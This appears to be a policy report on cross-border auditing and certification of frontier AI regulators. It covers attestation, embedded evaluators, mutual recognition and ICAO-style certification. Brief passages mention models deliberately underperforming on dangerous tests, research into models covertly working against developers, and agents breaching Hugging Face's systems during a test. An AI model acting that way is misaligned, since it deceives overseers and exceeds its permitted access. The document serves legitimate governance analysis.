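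The home inspectors could still deliberately lower the model's score by giving it poor instructions or too little time. To catch this, the foreign members could add a few harmless tasks that any model of that size should be able to do. Failure on those tasks would show that something was wrong with the test. The check would not catch a model that performed normally on harmless tasks and deliberately badly on dangerous ones, so the team would still need white-box work by people the home state trusted.

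Hardware attestation could reveal even less. A chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a record of what it has computed. The developer first registers a digital fingerprint of its model, a short code calculated from the model's file. The code can be used to check whether two files are the same, but not to rebuild the model. The inspector then supplies a test, the chip runs it, and the signed record links the score to that model. The inspector learns the score without handling the model, and can later check whether the developer has released the version it submitted for testing.

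A signed record is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. China might suspect a hidden weakness in an Nvidia chip, and the United States would probably not trust a Huawei one. The record also cannot show whether the test was good or whether managers ignored the result. Attestation is therefore most useful for narrow factual questions, such as the identity of a model or the size of a training run.

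The table combines Stein and colleagues' allocation with a possible division between international and national bodies. The last column is a judgement based on who could see each kind of evidence without learning too much.

| Type of audit | Within one country | Across borders |
|---|---|---|
| Standard black-box tests | Private auditors under public oversight | An international body or any capable state |
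| White-box and grey-box tests for critical risks | Public bodies and specialists they appoint | Home-state inspectors, with foreign members choosing some of the tests |
| Security | Mostly private auditors; public bodies for the most sensitive parts | Home state for the company and host state for the data centre; other states receive a grade |
| Governance | Private auditors under public oversight | Private auditors whom several states have accredited |
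| Size of the training run and identity of the model | Outside the allocation | An international body, using signed records from the chips |

### Joint tests by AI safety institutes

Governments have made the most joint progress on designing tests. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) describes a network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

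The network ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025 and published the results of another in July 2025. The February test examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work. Such a test benefits from the participation of several countries, because a single laboratory is unlikely to have people who can judge answers in all those languages.

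The July 2025 exercise tested agents, AI systems that can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the same Australian department, lists fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information among the subjects. Members divided the work, and the AI Office was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

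UK AISI said the goal was to improve the science of testing agents and develop common practices. The exercises were therefore more like a comparison of measuring instruments than an inspection. If two institutes test the same model and get different scores, they can look for the cause in their instructions, tools or scoring methods. Regulators need this work before they can rely on one another's results, but it doesn't give anyone the right to enter a developer's premises or delay a release.

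The published lists of participants in the February and July 2025 tests include every member except the United States. The lists may be incomplete, but a common method will have limited influence if the United States, where most frontier developers are based, does not help develop it. The other members would also lack the American centre's experience with unreleased models.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members changed the network's mandate and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the change reflects the growing importance of sound scientific methods for assessing AI. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported that the United Kingdom became the network's coordinator. The network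 has since published a document on best practice. Its scientific mandate makes it easier for governments with different views on regulation to remain members, but also moves the network further from any role in judging whether a particular model is safe.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators have gained deeper access than the network's joint tests require. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. These "embedded evaluators" were to have access similar to an employee's, so they could watch training, question staff and see how the company makes decisions.

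More than 100 researchers and others soon signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose how much access they had. They also want companies to use several evaluators with different expertise. They say an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it examines, and its pay should not depend on what it finds.

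Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, announced the same day as the letter, seems to conflict with the condition about other business. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the consulting firm will evaluate models through its AI business, Faculty, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for its work, whereas the non-profits with which it has discussed pilots would use their own money.

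Non-profit evaluators have ties of their own. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many members of the forum depend on a small circle of donors and have close links to industry. He notes that a METR board member used to advise Transluce, another evaluator. Two evaluators that share donors or advisers may make the same assumptions, so a company that appoints both may get less variety than it appears to, though these ties do not prove that a finding is biased.

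METR has the best access so far. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

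Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators can see information that would help malicious actors or competitors if the company published it. It is reasonable to have outside examiners review such information, but a company that controls publication can also suppress embarrassing findings that reveal no secrets.

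OpenAI announced its own arrangements in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations with different tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards.
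- Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Critics think these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

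The rules on interviews also limit what assessors can publish. Under the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can use an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's report of an ignored warning might therefore have little effect if OpenAI refused to confirm it and no documents supported it. Apollo could still tell the public that OpenAI had refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

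At both companies, the evaluators largely control how they judge the evidence, but the developer agrees to the questions and decides what the evaluators can see. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments at OpenAI addresses whether the company follows its own safety commitments. A public inspector with legal powers could ask that question without the company's agreement.

Better access would also help little without enough people to examine the material. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack with a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo's six people will have four months at OpenAI, which should allow a much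 closer examination.

These arrangements are still a substantial advance on testing a finished model from outside. They have also tested whether a developer can admit outsiders while protecting its methods. But the companies chose the evaluators, can decline to renew the arrangements and do not have to act on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on development decisions. The findings would matter more if a regulator made a licence depend on them. Foreign regulators have even less influence at present, since they can read the published reports but cannot choose the questions or see the redacted evidence.

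### Accepting another regulator's audit

If ten countries each audit a model before its release, the developer has to answer similar questions ten times, and each audit team is another possible source of leaks. Suppose each team independently has a 2% chance of leaking an important secret. The chance that at least one of the ten leaks is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Mutual recognition, an agreement between regulators to accept one another's audits, would avoid most of this repeated work and risk.

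Repeating an audit can still be worthwhile if the second team uses different methods. Let p be the chance, before any test, that a model has a dangerous capability, and let d be the chance that a test finds the capability if it exists. If the test never gives a false alarm, the chance that the model has the capability despite a clean result is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). With p at 10% and d at 80%, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2.2%. A second clean result lowers it to about 0.4% if the two tests miss capabilities independently of each other. If the second team copies the first team's method and misses the same capabilities, the chance stays at 2.2%.

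The regulator's honesty also matters. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the home regulator would pass a national champion's model whatever the test found. The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous would then be about 4.3%, nearly twice as high as with an honest regulator. A foreign regulator could reduce this risk by running its own test, but it might do just as well by insisting on a more independent auditor.

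Before accepting a result, a regulator needs to know exactly which version of the model the auditors tested. A version with its safeguards switched off shows what the model can do, while the version on sale shows what customers can easily make it do. The regulator also needs to know when the auditors tested it and what the developer has changed since. A digital fingerprint of the model would make both the version and any later changes easier to check.

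The accepting regulator also needs to know how hard the auditors tried. A score from one attempt without tools may be a poor guide to what a determined criminal could achieve in a week. The regulator should therefore receive the tasks, the instructions and sample answers from the model along with the score. Where secrecy prevents this, the regulator should at least know what is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it. METR's report on Anthropic did this by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

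To judge the auditors' independence, the regulator should know who chose and paid them, what other business they have with the developer, and who could change their report. A clean result from auditors the developer selected should count for less than one from auditors a public body appointed, at least until the developer's auditors have a good record.

A regulator can accept another country's evidence without accepting the decision based on it. If British inspectors find that a model completes 30% of a set of cyberattack tasks, Japan could use that figure and still apply a stricter pass mark. Japan would avoid repeating the test and would still decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. Accepting the British decision as well would save more work, but it makes sense only if the two countries already agree on the pass mark.

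Occasional checks would make it safer for one regulator to accept another's test results. Suppose the accepting regulator repeats one black-box test in five, chosen at random. If the home regulator had falsified ten results, and repeating a test always exposed a false one, the chance of escaping detection would be about 0.8^10, or 11%. The repeated tests would also reveal honest mistakes. AI safety institutes can prepare for such checks through their joint tests, because institutes that have already compared their methods can more easily tell whether two scores differ by too much.

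White-box results are harder to check because the regulator accepting them would need access to the model's internals to repeat the tests, and recognition was supposed to make that access unnecessary. Close allies might rely on each other's inspectors, as they do when they share intelligence. The United States and China probably would not, so recognition between them could begin only with signed records from chips that both sides trusted and black-box tests that each side could repeat. Any agreement should also require the auditing country to report immediately any evidence of danger that emerges later, and let its partners suspend recognition while they investigate.

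## How an international body certifies national regulators

Before a regulator accepts another state's audits, it has to decide whether that state's regulator does its job well. If 30 states each assessed the other 29, they would carry out 870 assessments. A common body could assess each state once and share the results. Jurisdictional certification is a finding by such a body that a state's laws and regulator meet an agreed standard.

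Trager and colleagues modeled their certification plan on aviation, shipping and finance. The International AI Organization they propose would develop minimum standards with national regulators and companies, then check whether each state had adopted the standards in law and could reliably enforce them. Because its reviewers would examine regulators rather than developers, the organization would see few of the developers' secrets.

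### From the standard to the loss of a certificate

Trager and colleagues leave most of the certification procedure open, but there is a detailed model in aviation, where the UN agency ICAO has audited national regulators since 1999. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes the rules. An invented case shows how similar rules could work for AI.

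Suppose South Korea applies for certification. The standard requires a state to license large training runs, inspect large data centres and act on violations. It doesn't specify how, so South Korea can create a new agency or give the work to an existing ministry.

The reviewers start with documents, checking whether Korean law lets the regulator demand records, enter buildings and stop a training run. Then they visit the regulator, count its technical staff, read a sample of licence files and ask what happened the last time an inspector found a problem. The files may contain company secrets, but Korean officials could black out the training methods and leave the dates, findings and orders. The reviewers could also compare the regulator's list of data centres with records of chip sales. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation track where AI chips are and who owns them, partly for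 this reason.

The reviewers conclude that the law is adequate but that the regulator has inspected only two of the country's twelve large data centres, so they issue a finding. Under ICAO's rules, auditors issue one whenever they can't obtain enough evidence of compliance, so the state has to prove that it complies. The same rule would suit AI, because a regulator that keeps no records of its inspections may not have carried them out.

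South Korea then hires inspectors and visits the other ten sites. ICAO can check a new law or written procedure from its headquarters, but it sends a team if it needs to see how officials work. It closes a finding only after the state has fixed every deficiency listed and ICAO has verified the evidence. This can take years. According to African Pilot (2026), Nigeria scored 57.5% for its oversight of airports in a 2023 audit, with 53 unsatisfactory answers. A follow-up mission in April 2026 gave Nigeria a preliminary score of 95.16%.

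Some failures are too serious to leave uncorrected for three years. ICAO calls the worst ones significant safety concerns, by which it means that the state isn't providing enough oversight, not necessarily that an airline or aircraft is unsafe. ICAO gives the technical details to all its members so that they can decide how to respond. An international AI body could likewise suspend a regulator's certificate if, for example, the regulator knowingly let an unlicensed training run finish. It could then withdraw the certificate if the state did nothing within a few months.

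Withdrawing a regulator's certification would need a transition period. If hospitals in Japan and Australia used a Korean model, an overnight ban could hurt their patients more than the Korean regulator's failure had. One answer is to ban new Korean models immediately and give existing customers time to switch.

### Refusing products and withholding chips

The organisation could not fine a state, so the penalty would come from other states' trade laws. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, certified states would admit an AI product only if its whole supply chain lay in certified states. If a German company built accounting software on a model from an uncertified country, France would have to refuse the software even though Germany was certified.

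Certified states could also stop exporting chips, models and other inputs to uncertified ones. A certified state might still be refused these goods, since governments also restrict chips for reasons such as military rivalry. States already coordinate export controls on missile technology and on materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Under a "no undercut" policy, a buyer that one participating state has refused can't easily buy from another.

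The import ban would most hurt countries that sell AI abroad, because they would lose customers. Countries that want to attract data centres would suffer more from the export ban, which would cut off their supply of chips, so that ban would be the better defence against a host state that offers light rules to bring in foreign developers. A country that neither sells AI nor hosts much computing would lose little under either ban, but it would also have little frontier training to regulate.

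### Why states would enforce the bans

States often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather let the others bear the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten certified states could each refuse AI products from an uncertified one. Each refusal costs the refusing state 3 in higher prices, and the pressure it puts on the uncertified state is worth 1 to each of the ten. The group gains 10 from each refusal, but the refusing state pays 3 and gets back only 1, so all ten would keep buying.

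Trager and colleagues would change this by making enforcement of the bans a condition of certification. A state that kept buying the products would lose its own certificate and its access to the other nine markets. If that access is worth 8, a state would lose a net 2 by refusing the products and 8 by continuing to buy them, so each state refuses. Enforcement becomes the default, and states that wanted to avoid it would have to agree to change the rules.

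Enforcement is still political under this condition, because the organisation has to withdraw the certificate of any member that fails to apply the bans. The difficult decision falls to one body instead of ten governments, and a government that wants to keep buying will put pressure on that body. Trager and colleagues also concede that founding states would need more political will to accept this version than one that only asked them to adopt the bans.

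### What happens when a large market leaves

The stronger version depends on certified states making up a large share of the market. Let m be their share of the world market for AI, and let r be the cost of meeting the standard, as a fraction of the value of trade with the whole world. Certified and uncertified states can't trade with each other, so a certified state gets m − r and an uncertified state gets 1 − m. If trade is all that matters, a state gains from certification when m is greater than (1 + r)/2.

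If r is 10%, the certified states need more than 55% of the market. If they have 70%, a member gets 60 (70 minus 10) and an outsider gets 30, so membership is attractive. If a country with 25% of the market then leaves, the certified share falls to 45%. A member now gets 35 and an outsider gets 55, so other members have a reason to leave too. Each departure makes the next more likely, and Trager and colleagues warn of such a cascade if a key state left. The agreement might then collapse or shrink to the weaker version, in which each state decides for itself whether to restrict trade.

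States also value safety, which would keep some in the agreement below 55%. But the same calculation is a problem at the start, when few states have certificates and banning trade with everyone else would be very expensive. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest beginning with perhaps just a few major players. That could work if the United States were among them, because its companies sell so many of the leading models. A group without the United States would do better to certify states first and begin the bans once its members had well over half the market. The longer report allows for this by making the bans compulsory only after some lead time.

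### Trade law

An uncertified state could complain that the bans violate World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Trager and colleagues think the bans could be lawful. The main agreements on goods and services let governments restrict trade to protect life and health, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protecting their own industry. The agreements also have exceptions for essential security interests. A separate agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their product rules on international standards where they can, and the new organisation's standards could serve that purpose.

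To rely on the safety exception, a government may have to show that its ban is necessary. WTO judges consider how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how far the ban restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues are confident that preventing serious harm from AI is important enough. They say that how much a ban contributes to that aim and whether there is a reasonable alternative depend on how governments design the ban.

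The bans look most open to challenge on the ground that alternatives exist. A ban on a whole country would also exclude careful companies based there, and they could argue that the importing state should test their models instead. Testing a finished model, however, misses much of what a regulator checks, such as security during training. This argument is convincing for frontier models, but much less so for accounting software that contains an older model. The bans would therefore be easier to defend if governments limited them to frontier models and products built on them. Governments would also have to hold their own companies to the same standard.

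States have made few specific commitments about AI, so it is uncertain how far trade law covers it. Trager and colleagues assume that trade law does apply to AI, because WTO judges have applied older rules to new technologies.

### How aviation audits work

ICAO's audits provide the most detailed evidence on how well certification might work. Between 2022 and 2024, its auditors assessed states using a list of 790 questions on subjects such as pilots' licences, airports and accident investigation. They mark each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory, and a state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.

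The main score gives every question the same weight, so a missing training record counts as much as a failure to ground a dangerous aircraft. To correct for this, ICAO also calculates a score from only the priority questions, which cover the matters that most affect safety.

ICAO leaves penalties to its members. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, assesses for itself whether other countries meet ICAO standards. According to Trager and colleagues, if a country fails, the FAA can prohibit all of that country's airlines from operating in the United States. The FAA assesses the country's regulator, not individual airlines, so even a well-run airline can lose its American routes. That gives the airline a strong reason to press its government for better regulation. China and the European Union have related policies, so few countries with international airlines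 can ignore the standards.

By January 2025, ICAO had audited 187 member states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic. The table gives average scores across 159 states for the eight elements that ICAO considers essential to a safety regulator. The last column lists what each element could mean for AI.

| Element | 2014 | 2024 | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic law | 73.9% | 78.3% | A statute that covers frontier training |
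| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | Thresholds and security rules |
| Public authority and its functions | 60.8% | 72.6% | A regulator with a budget and clear duties |
| Qualified staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | People who can judge an evaluation |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% | Test methods and secure computers |
| Licensing | 69.4% | 74.0% | Checks before a training run |
| Continuing inspection | 58.6% | 63.1% | Visits to developers and data centres |
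| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | Orders that developers obey in time |

The overall average score rose from 62.5% to 68.7%. States improved most in staffing and in setting up their authorities, and least in resolving the problems that inspectors found. According to Asian Aviation, resolving problems was still among the greatest weaknesses in 2025, along with staffing and inspection.

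Progress was also uneven. ICAO compared 89 repeat audits with the previous ones. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of about 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of about 15. ICAO takes the overall average gain of about five points as evidence that the audits help. But because so many scores fell, an AI certificate would need an expiry date.

### Whether the audits made flying safer

Higher scores matter only if they lead to fewer accidents. Trager and colleagues point out that the number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried several thousand times as many passengers. ICAO itself reports far fewer fatal accidents since 1999 than projected if the accident rate had not improved.

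Neither comparison shows how much of the improvement came from the audits. Aircraft, navigation and weather forecasting also got better. ICAO's projection assumes that the accident rate after 1999 would have stayed at its lowest level between 1975 and 1999, so the estimated improvement includes any gains that better technology would have brought anyway. ICAO acknowledges that technology and other safety measures contributed. A better test would be whether countries that improved their scores later had fewer accidents than similar countries that didn't.

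An international AI organisation would find it even harder to measure its own effects. Aviation has had enough accidents to show a trend, but the catastrophes that frontier regulation is meant to prevent may never have happened before. The organisation would have to rely on indirect signs, such as how often developers broke their security rules or how quickly regulators dealt with incidents.

### Shipping and finance

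States that fail an audit by the International Maritime Organization (IMO) risk having their ships detained or turned away abroad. Trager and colleagues add that ships that have used ports in a non-compliant country can face expensive inspections and delays.

Inspection in port also lets the receiving state catch faults, such as a rotten lifeboat, that a careless registering country missed. The nearest equivalent for AI is a black-box test by the importing state, which could reveal a missing safeguard but not poor security at the developer's offices. Trager and colleagues report that states have successfully put some maritime rules into domestic law, and they want states to do the same with the AI bans. They give no figures for the effect of the IMO's audits on safety.

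The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It assesses whether a country has adopted its 40 recommendations and, separately, whether the authorities achieve 11 practical outcomes. Countries with weak measures can end up on a public "grey" or "black" list. Banks elsewhere may then check transactions with those countries more closely or refuse business from them, so much of the pressure comes from private companies protecting themselves. Cloud providers and insurers might respond the same way to a similar list for AI, without waiting for a government ban.

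According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This is the largest improvement in any of the three fields, but it doesn't show that money laundering has fallen. Trager and colleagues note that trends in laundering are hard to assess and that experts disagree about how effective the FATF has been.

| Organisation | What it assesses | What can follow a bad result | Measured effects |
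|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | National aviation laws and regulators | Other states bar the country's airlines | Average score up six points in ten years; fewer accidents, partly for other reasons |
| IMO | Whether states follow shipping standards | Other states detain the country's ships or refuse them entry | Trager and colleagues report none |
| FATF | 40 recommendations and 11 practical outcomes | A place on a public list, and more caution from foreign banks | Compliance up from 36% to 76% in ten years; effect on crime uncertain |

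### Which treaties achieve their aims

These three organisations may be unusual successes. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, looked at treaties in general. They searched 11 databases and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. They converted the results to a common statistical scale to combine effects as different as pollution levels and trade flows.

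Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports no measurable effects for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some treaties may have done harm. Studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, possibly because repressive governments signed it for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

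Outside trade and finance, enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from the treaty body, was the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. For AI, this suggests that reviewing states and publishing their scores would achieve little unless states faced consequences for a bad result. This supports Trager and colleagues' decision to tie certification to trade.

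The evidence is limited because the 224 studies cover a small part of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist, and some treaties may look ineffective because nobody has studied them well. Governments may also accept strong enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to obey. In that case, adding trade bans to an unpopular AI agreement wouldn't make it work, because states would refuse to join. The result for maritime treaties also weakens the case for the proposal, which uses shipping as one of its three models.

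Treaties negotiated by more countries have generally had smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators weakened the text to satisfy everyone. This favours starting an AI organisation with a small group of states. Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* reports that effects were much smaller when researchers measured them from ratification than from signature, and that there were none from the date a treaty took legal force. Governments may make most of their changes while they are negotiating or joining. An AI organisation could therefore require a working regulator before it issued the first certificate, instead of accepting a promise to build one.

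Some scholars doubt that states would create such a body. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, warns that comparisons with organisations from decades ago often underestimate how much world politics has changed. States now tend to adapt existing bodies, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties. Trager and colleagues' proposal partly answers this doubt, because the organisation wouldn't need a treaty to give it special powers. A group of states could set it up and refer to its certificates in their own trade laws.

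### Products without a border

An airline has to land its aircraft, and officials at the destination can stop them from taking off again, but a customer in a certified state can use a foreign AI model over the internet without anything passing through customs. If the developer has published the model's parameters, anyone can copy them, and no later decision about the developer's home state will recall those copies.

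It is also difficult to know which model a product contains. The Forest Stewardship Council has a similar problem, because certified wood looks like any other wood, so it certifies every company that handles the wood on its way to the customer. Software can pass through many more companies, and one of them could use a banned model to design a car without leaving any trace in the car.

Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to keep evolving. They also point to techniques for marking digital files and detecting changes to them. These could help honest companies prove where a model came from, but would be less useful against a company that removed the marks.

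Bans on products from an uncertified state are mainly meant to make that state improve its regulator, so they need to cut off a large part of its companies' income but don't have to stop every user. Banks, hospitals and big manufacturers buy software under contracts, and most would avoid a product that could get them fined. A terrorist looking for help with a pathogen would ignore the ban, so it gives little direct protection against the state's most dangerous models. The pressure would also be weak on a state whose developers gave their models away, since they would have fewer sales to lose.

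Chips are easier to stop because they are physical and only a few companies make the best ones. But smugglers have taken large numbers into China despite American export controls. A chip ban also works slowly, because an uncertified state can keep using the chips it already has.

### Good laws and weak enforcement

A government can pass an excellent law to get a certificate and then fail to enforce it. ICAO's figures suggest that this is common. In its western and central African region, the average score in 2024 was 82.6% for basic law but 35.7% for resolving safety problems. In its European and North Atlantic region, the scores were 84.5% and 70.5%. The two regions scored almost equally on law, so an organisation that read only statutes would have missed most of the difference between them.

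Regulators in poorer countries often fall short because they lack money and inspectors. In a country with a leading AI company, the regulator may instead lack the will to enforce the rules, which is harder for reviewers to detect. It could keep perfect records of its inspections and still approve every application from that company.

Trager and colleagues would have the organisation assess results as well as laws, as the FATF does with its 11 outcomes. For AI, reviewers could check how often the regulator had refused or delayed a training run, and how long developers took to fix the problems it found. They could also give the regulator a fictional application with a serious flaw and see whether its staff noticed. None of these checks is conclusive. A regulator might refuse nothing because its developers were careful, though one that had never asked for a change would need to explain why.

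The reviews would also have to be frequent. ICAO carried out about 36 audits between 2022 and 2024, apart from narrower reviews and follow-up visits. At that rate it would need about 16 years to audit all 193 members, so it chooses states according to risk and monitors the others remotely. An AI organisation could review the few states with frontier developers every year and the rest less often, but only if they let the reviewers in. ICAO (2025) reports that states asked to postpone about 30% of its audits of airport and airline security in the same three years, often so late that it couldn't audit another state instead. If a state's certificate lapsed automatically when it postponed a review, the state would no longer benefit from the delay.

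### States too large to decertify

Withdrawing a certificate from a small country would do the other members little harm, but withdrawing one from the United States would require them to give up many of the best models, and their own companies would protest. The American government could also retaliate by withholding chips. American companies depend on foreign suppliers too, including chip factories in Taiwan and Dutch chipmaking machines, so the other members would have some influence if they were willing to use it against their largest supplier of AI.

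It is unclear from ICAO's record whether an international body can act against a major power. At the end of 2024, nine significant safety concerns remained open in six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Russia's inclusion shows that ICAO can name a powerful state. But Western governments had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, so they gave up very little by accepting the finding. A finding against the United States or China would be a much harder test.

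Trager and colleagues accept that the major powers have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear energy. They reply mainly that these states still share some interests, such as preventing catastrophes and keeping dangerous models away from small groups that could threaten them. A large state might also accept review of its own regulator in exchange for having everyone else's reviewed. This seems most likely where the state fears that its own developers will move abroad. The United States could gain from a system that stopped its developers from training in a country with weaker rules, even if it never expected to lose its own certificate.

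Smaller penalties would make a threat against a large state more believable. The organisation could certify a state separately for each type of task, so that a regulator with poor security inspections lost only its approval for new frontier models. If the American regulator lost that approval, other countries would refuse the next American model but keep the ones their hospitals and banks already used. The developer would lose sales of its newest and most expensive product, while the countries applying the ban would face much less disruption than if they had to stop using every American model.

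## States that cannot run their own audits

Most governments could not pass a certification review for frontier AI today, because they employ nobody who can examine a developer or test its models. They can try to build that ability, borrow it or go without. The right choice depends on what the ability costs and how much of it a state needs.

### What an audit capability takes

Specialists are the largest expense. An auditor needs engineers who can get the best performance out of a model, and biologists or security experts who can tell whether its answers are dangerous. According to FedScoop, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that such people could easily earn more in private companies, and said he hoped to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". Edwards reports that the American testing centre also works with evaluators from other federal agencies. A country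 without nuclear laboratories or a large intelligence service has fewer government experts to draw on.

IFP, an American think tank, estimated the budget of a fully equipped American centre and allowed only 8% as much for computing power as for staff and overheads. But a testing body may also use computers that other parts of government have paid for. UK AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources, and few small countries own anything similar.

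Auditors also need secure premises. Their results can show criminals how to misuse a model, and a leaked test becomes useless if developers train their next models on it. The American centre can run some of its tests in classified facilities.

A state also needs legal access and the developer's cooperation. A parliament can give its regulator the right to inspect developers, but the regulator can do little with it if no developer has an office or a data centre in the country. The British and American institutes get unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards, through agreements with developers. A developer has good reasons to cooperate with the British and American governments, but it is unlikely to prepare special versions of a model for 150 others.

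Stein and colleagues estimated the necessary staff by asking specialists how many people it would take to audit one model. Eleven replied: three from AI companies, three from government testing teams, three from non-profits and two from universities. If the risks from AI turn out to be high, four of the most demanding kinds of test would each occupy between 10 and 100 people for a month:

- attempts by weapons experts to draw dangerous help out of the model
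- tests of its hidden abilities and tendencies, with white-box access
- studies of how people behave when they use it
- studies of its effects on society

Together these tests would take 40 to 400 person-months per model. That range is too wide, and comes from too few people, to base a budget on. Judging the evidence would take far less work, an estimated 3 to 20 people for a month, usually without access to the model. A small state might therefore be able to judge the evidence even if it could never afford to collect it.

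Stein and colleagues also estimated staffing needs from other industries. They calculated how many auditing staff American regulators have per billion dollars of an industry's revenue, then scaled the result to an American AI industry worth $25 billion. AI would need 600 to 900 auditing staff at the aviation regulator's ratio, 100 to 200 at the ratio for medical devices, and 1,250 to 2,000 at the ratio for nuclear cybersecurity, though this last ratio is based on only about 40 employees. It would need fewer than 30 at the ratio for company accounts, where private firms do most of the auditing. Stein and colleagues based their forecast of hundreds of auditing staff on the higher figures, but they call their estimates rough.

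Revenue is a particularly poor guide to how many auditors a country needs if the country has no AI industry, since it would be given none. But its hospitals may use the same model as American hospitals, and testing that model thoroughly takes as much work in Ghana as in the United States.

### Who has the capacity now

UK AISI receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. According to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), the British budget of October 2026 gave it another £120 million, nearly two years of funding at the current rate.

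The American centre is much smaller. IFP reports that the centre has about $15 million for fiscal 2026, including part of a loan from a federal technology fund, and the president has requested $27 million for the following year. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. IFP estimates that a minimal American centre would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million, and that each technical employee costs about $350,000. Those budgets also pay for research, standards and briefings, so a body that only ran audits could cost less.

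The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many do other work. Funding elsewhere is modest. In 2024, Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, enough for roughly 20 technical posts at IFP's American rate. In late 2025, Australia announced A$29.9 million for its own institute.

The number of states with such a body depends on what one counts. The international network of institutes has nine countries and the European Union as members, and it covers 35 states if every EU member counts as covered by the AI Office. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes a second wave of institutes in countries including India, Brazil and Israel, and China has also set up a body. Even on this generous count, about 150 of the UN's 193 members have no such body. The true number is higher because, according to the paper, some network members have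 no formal institute. The network has one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America.

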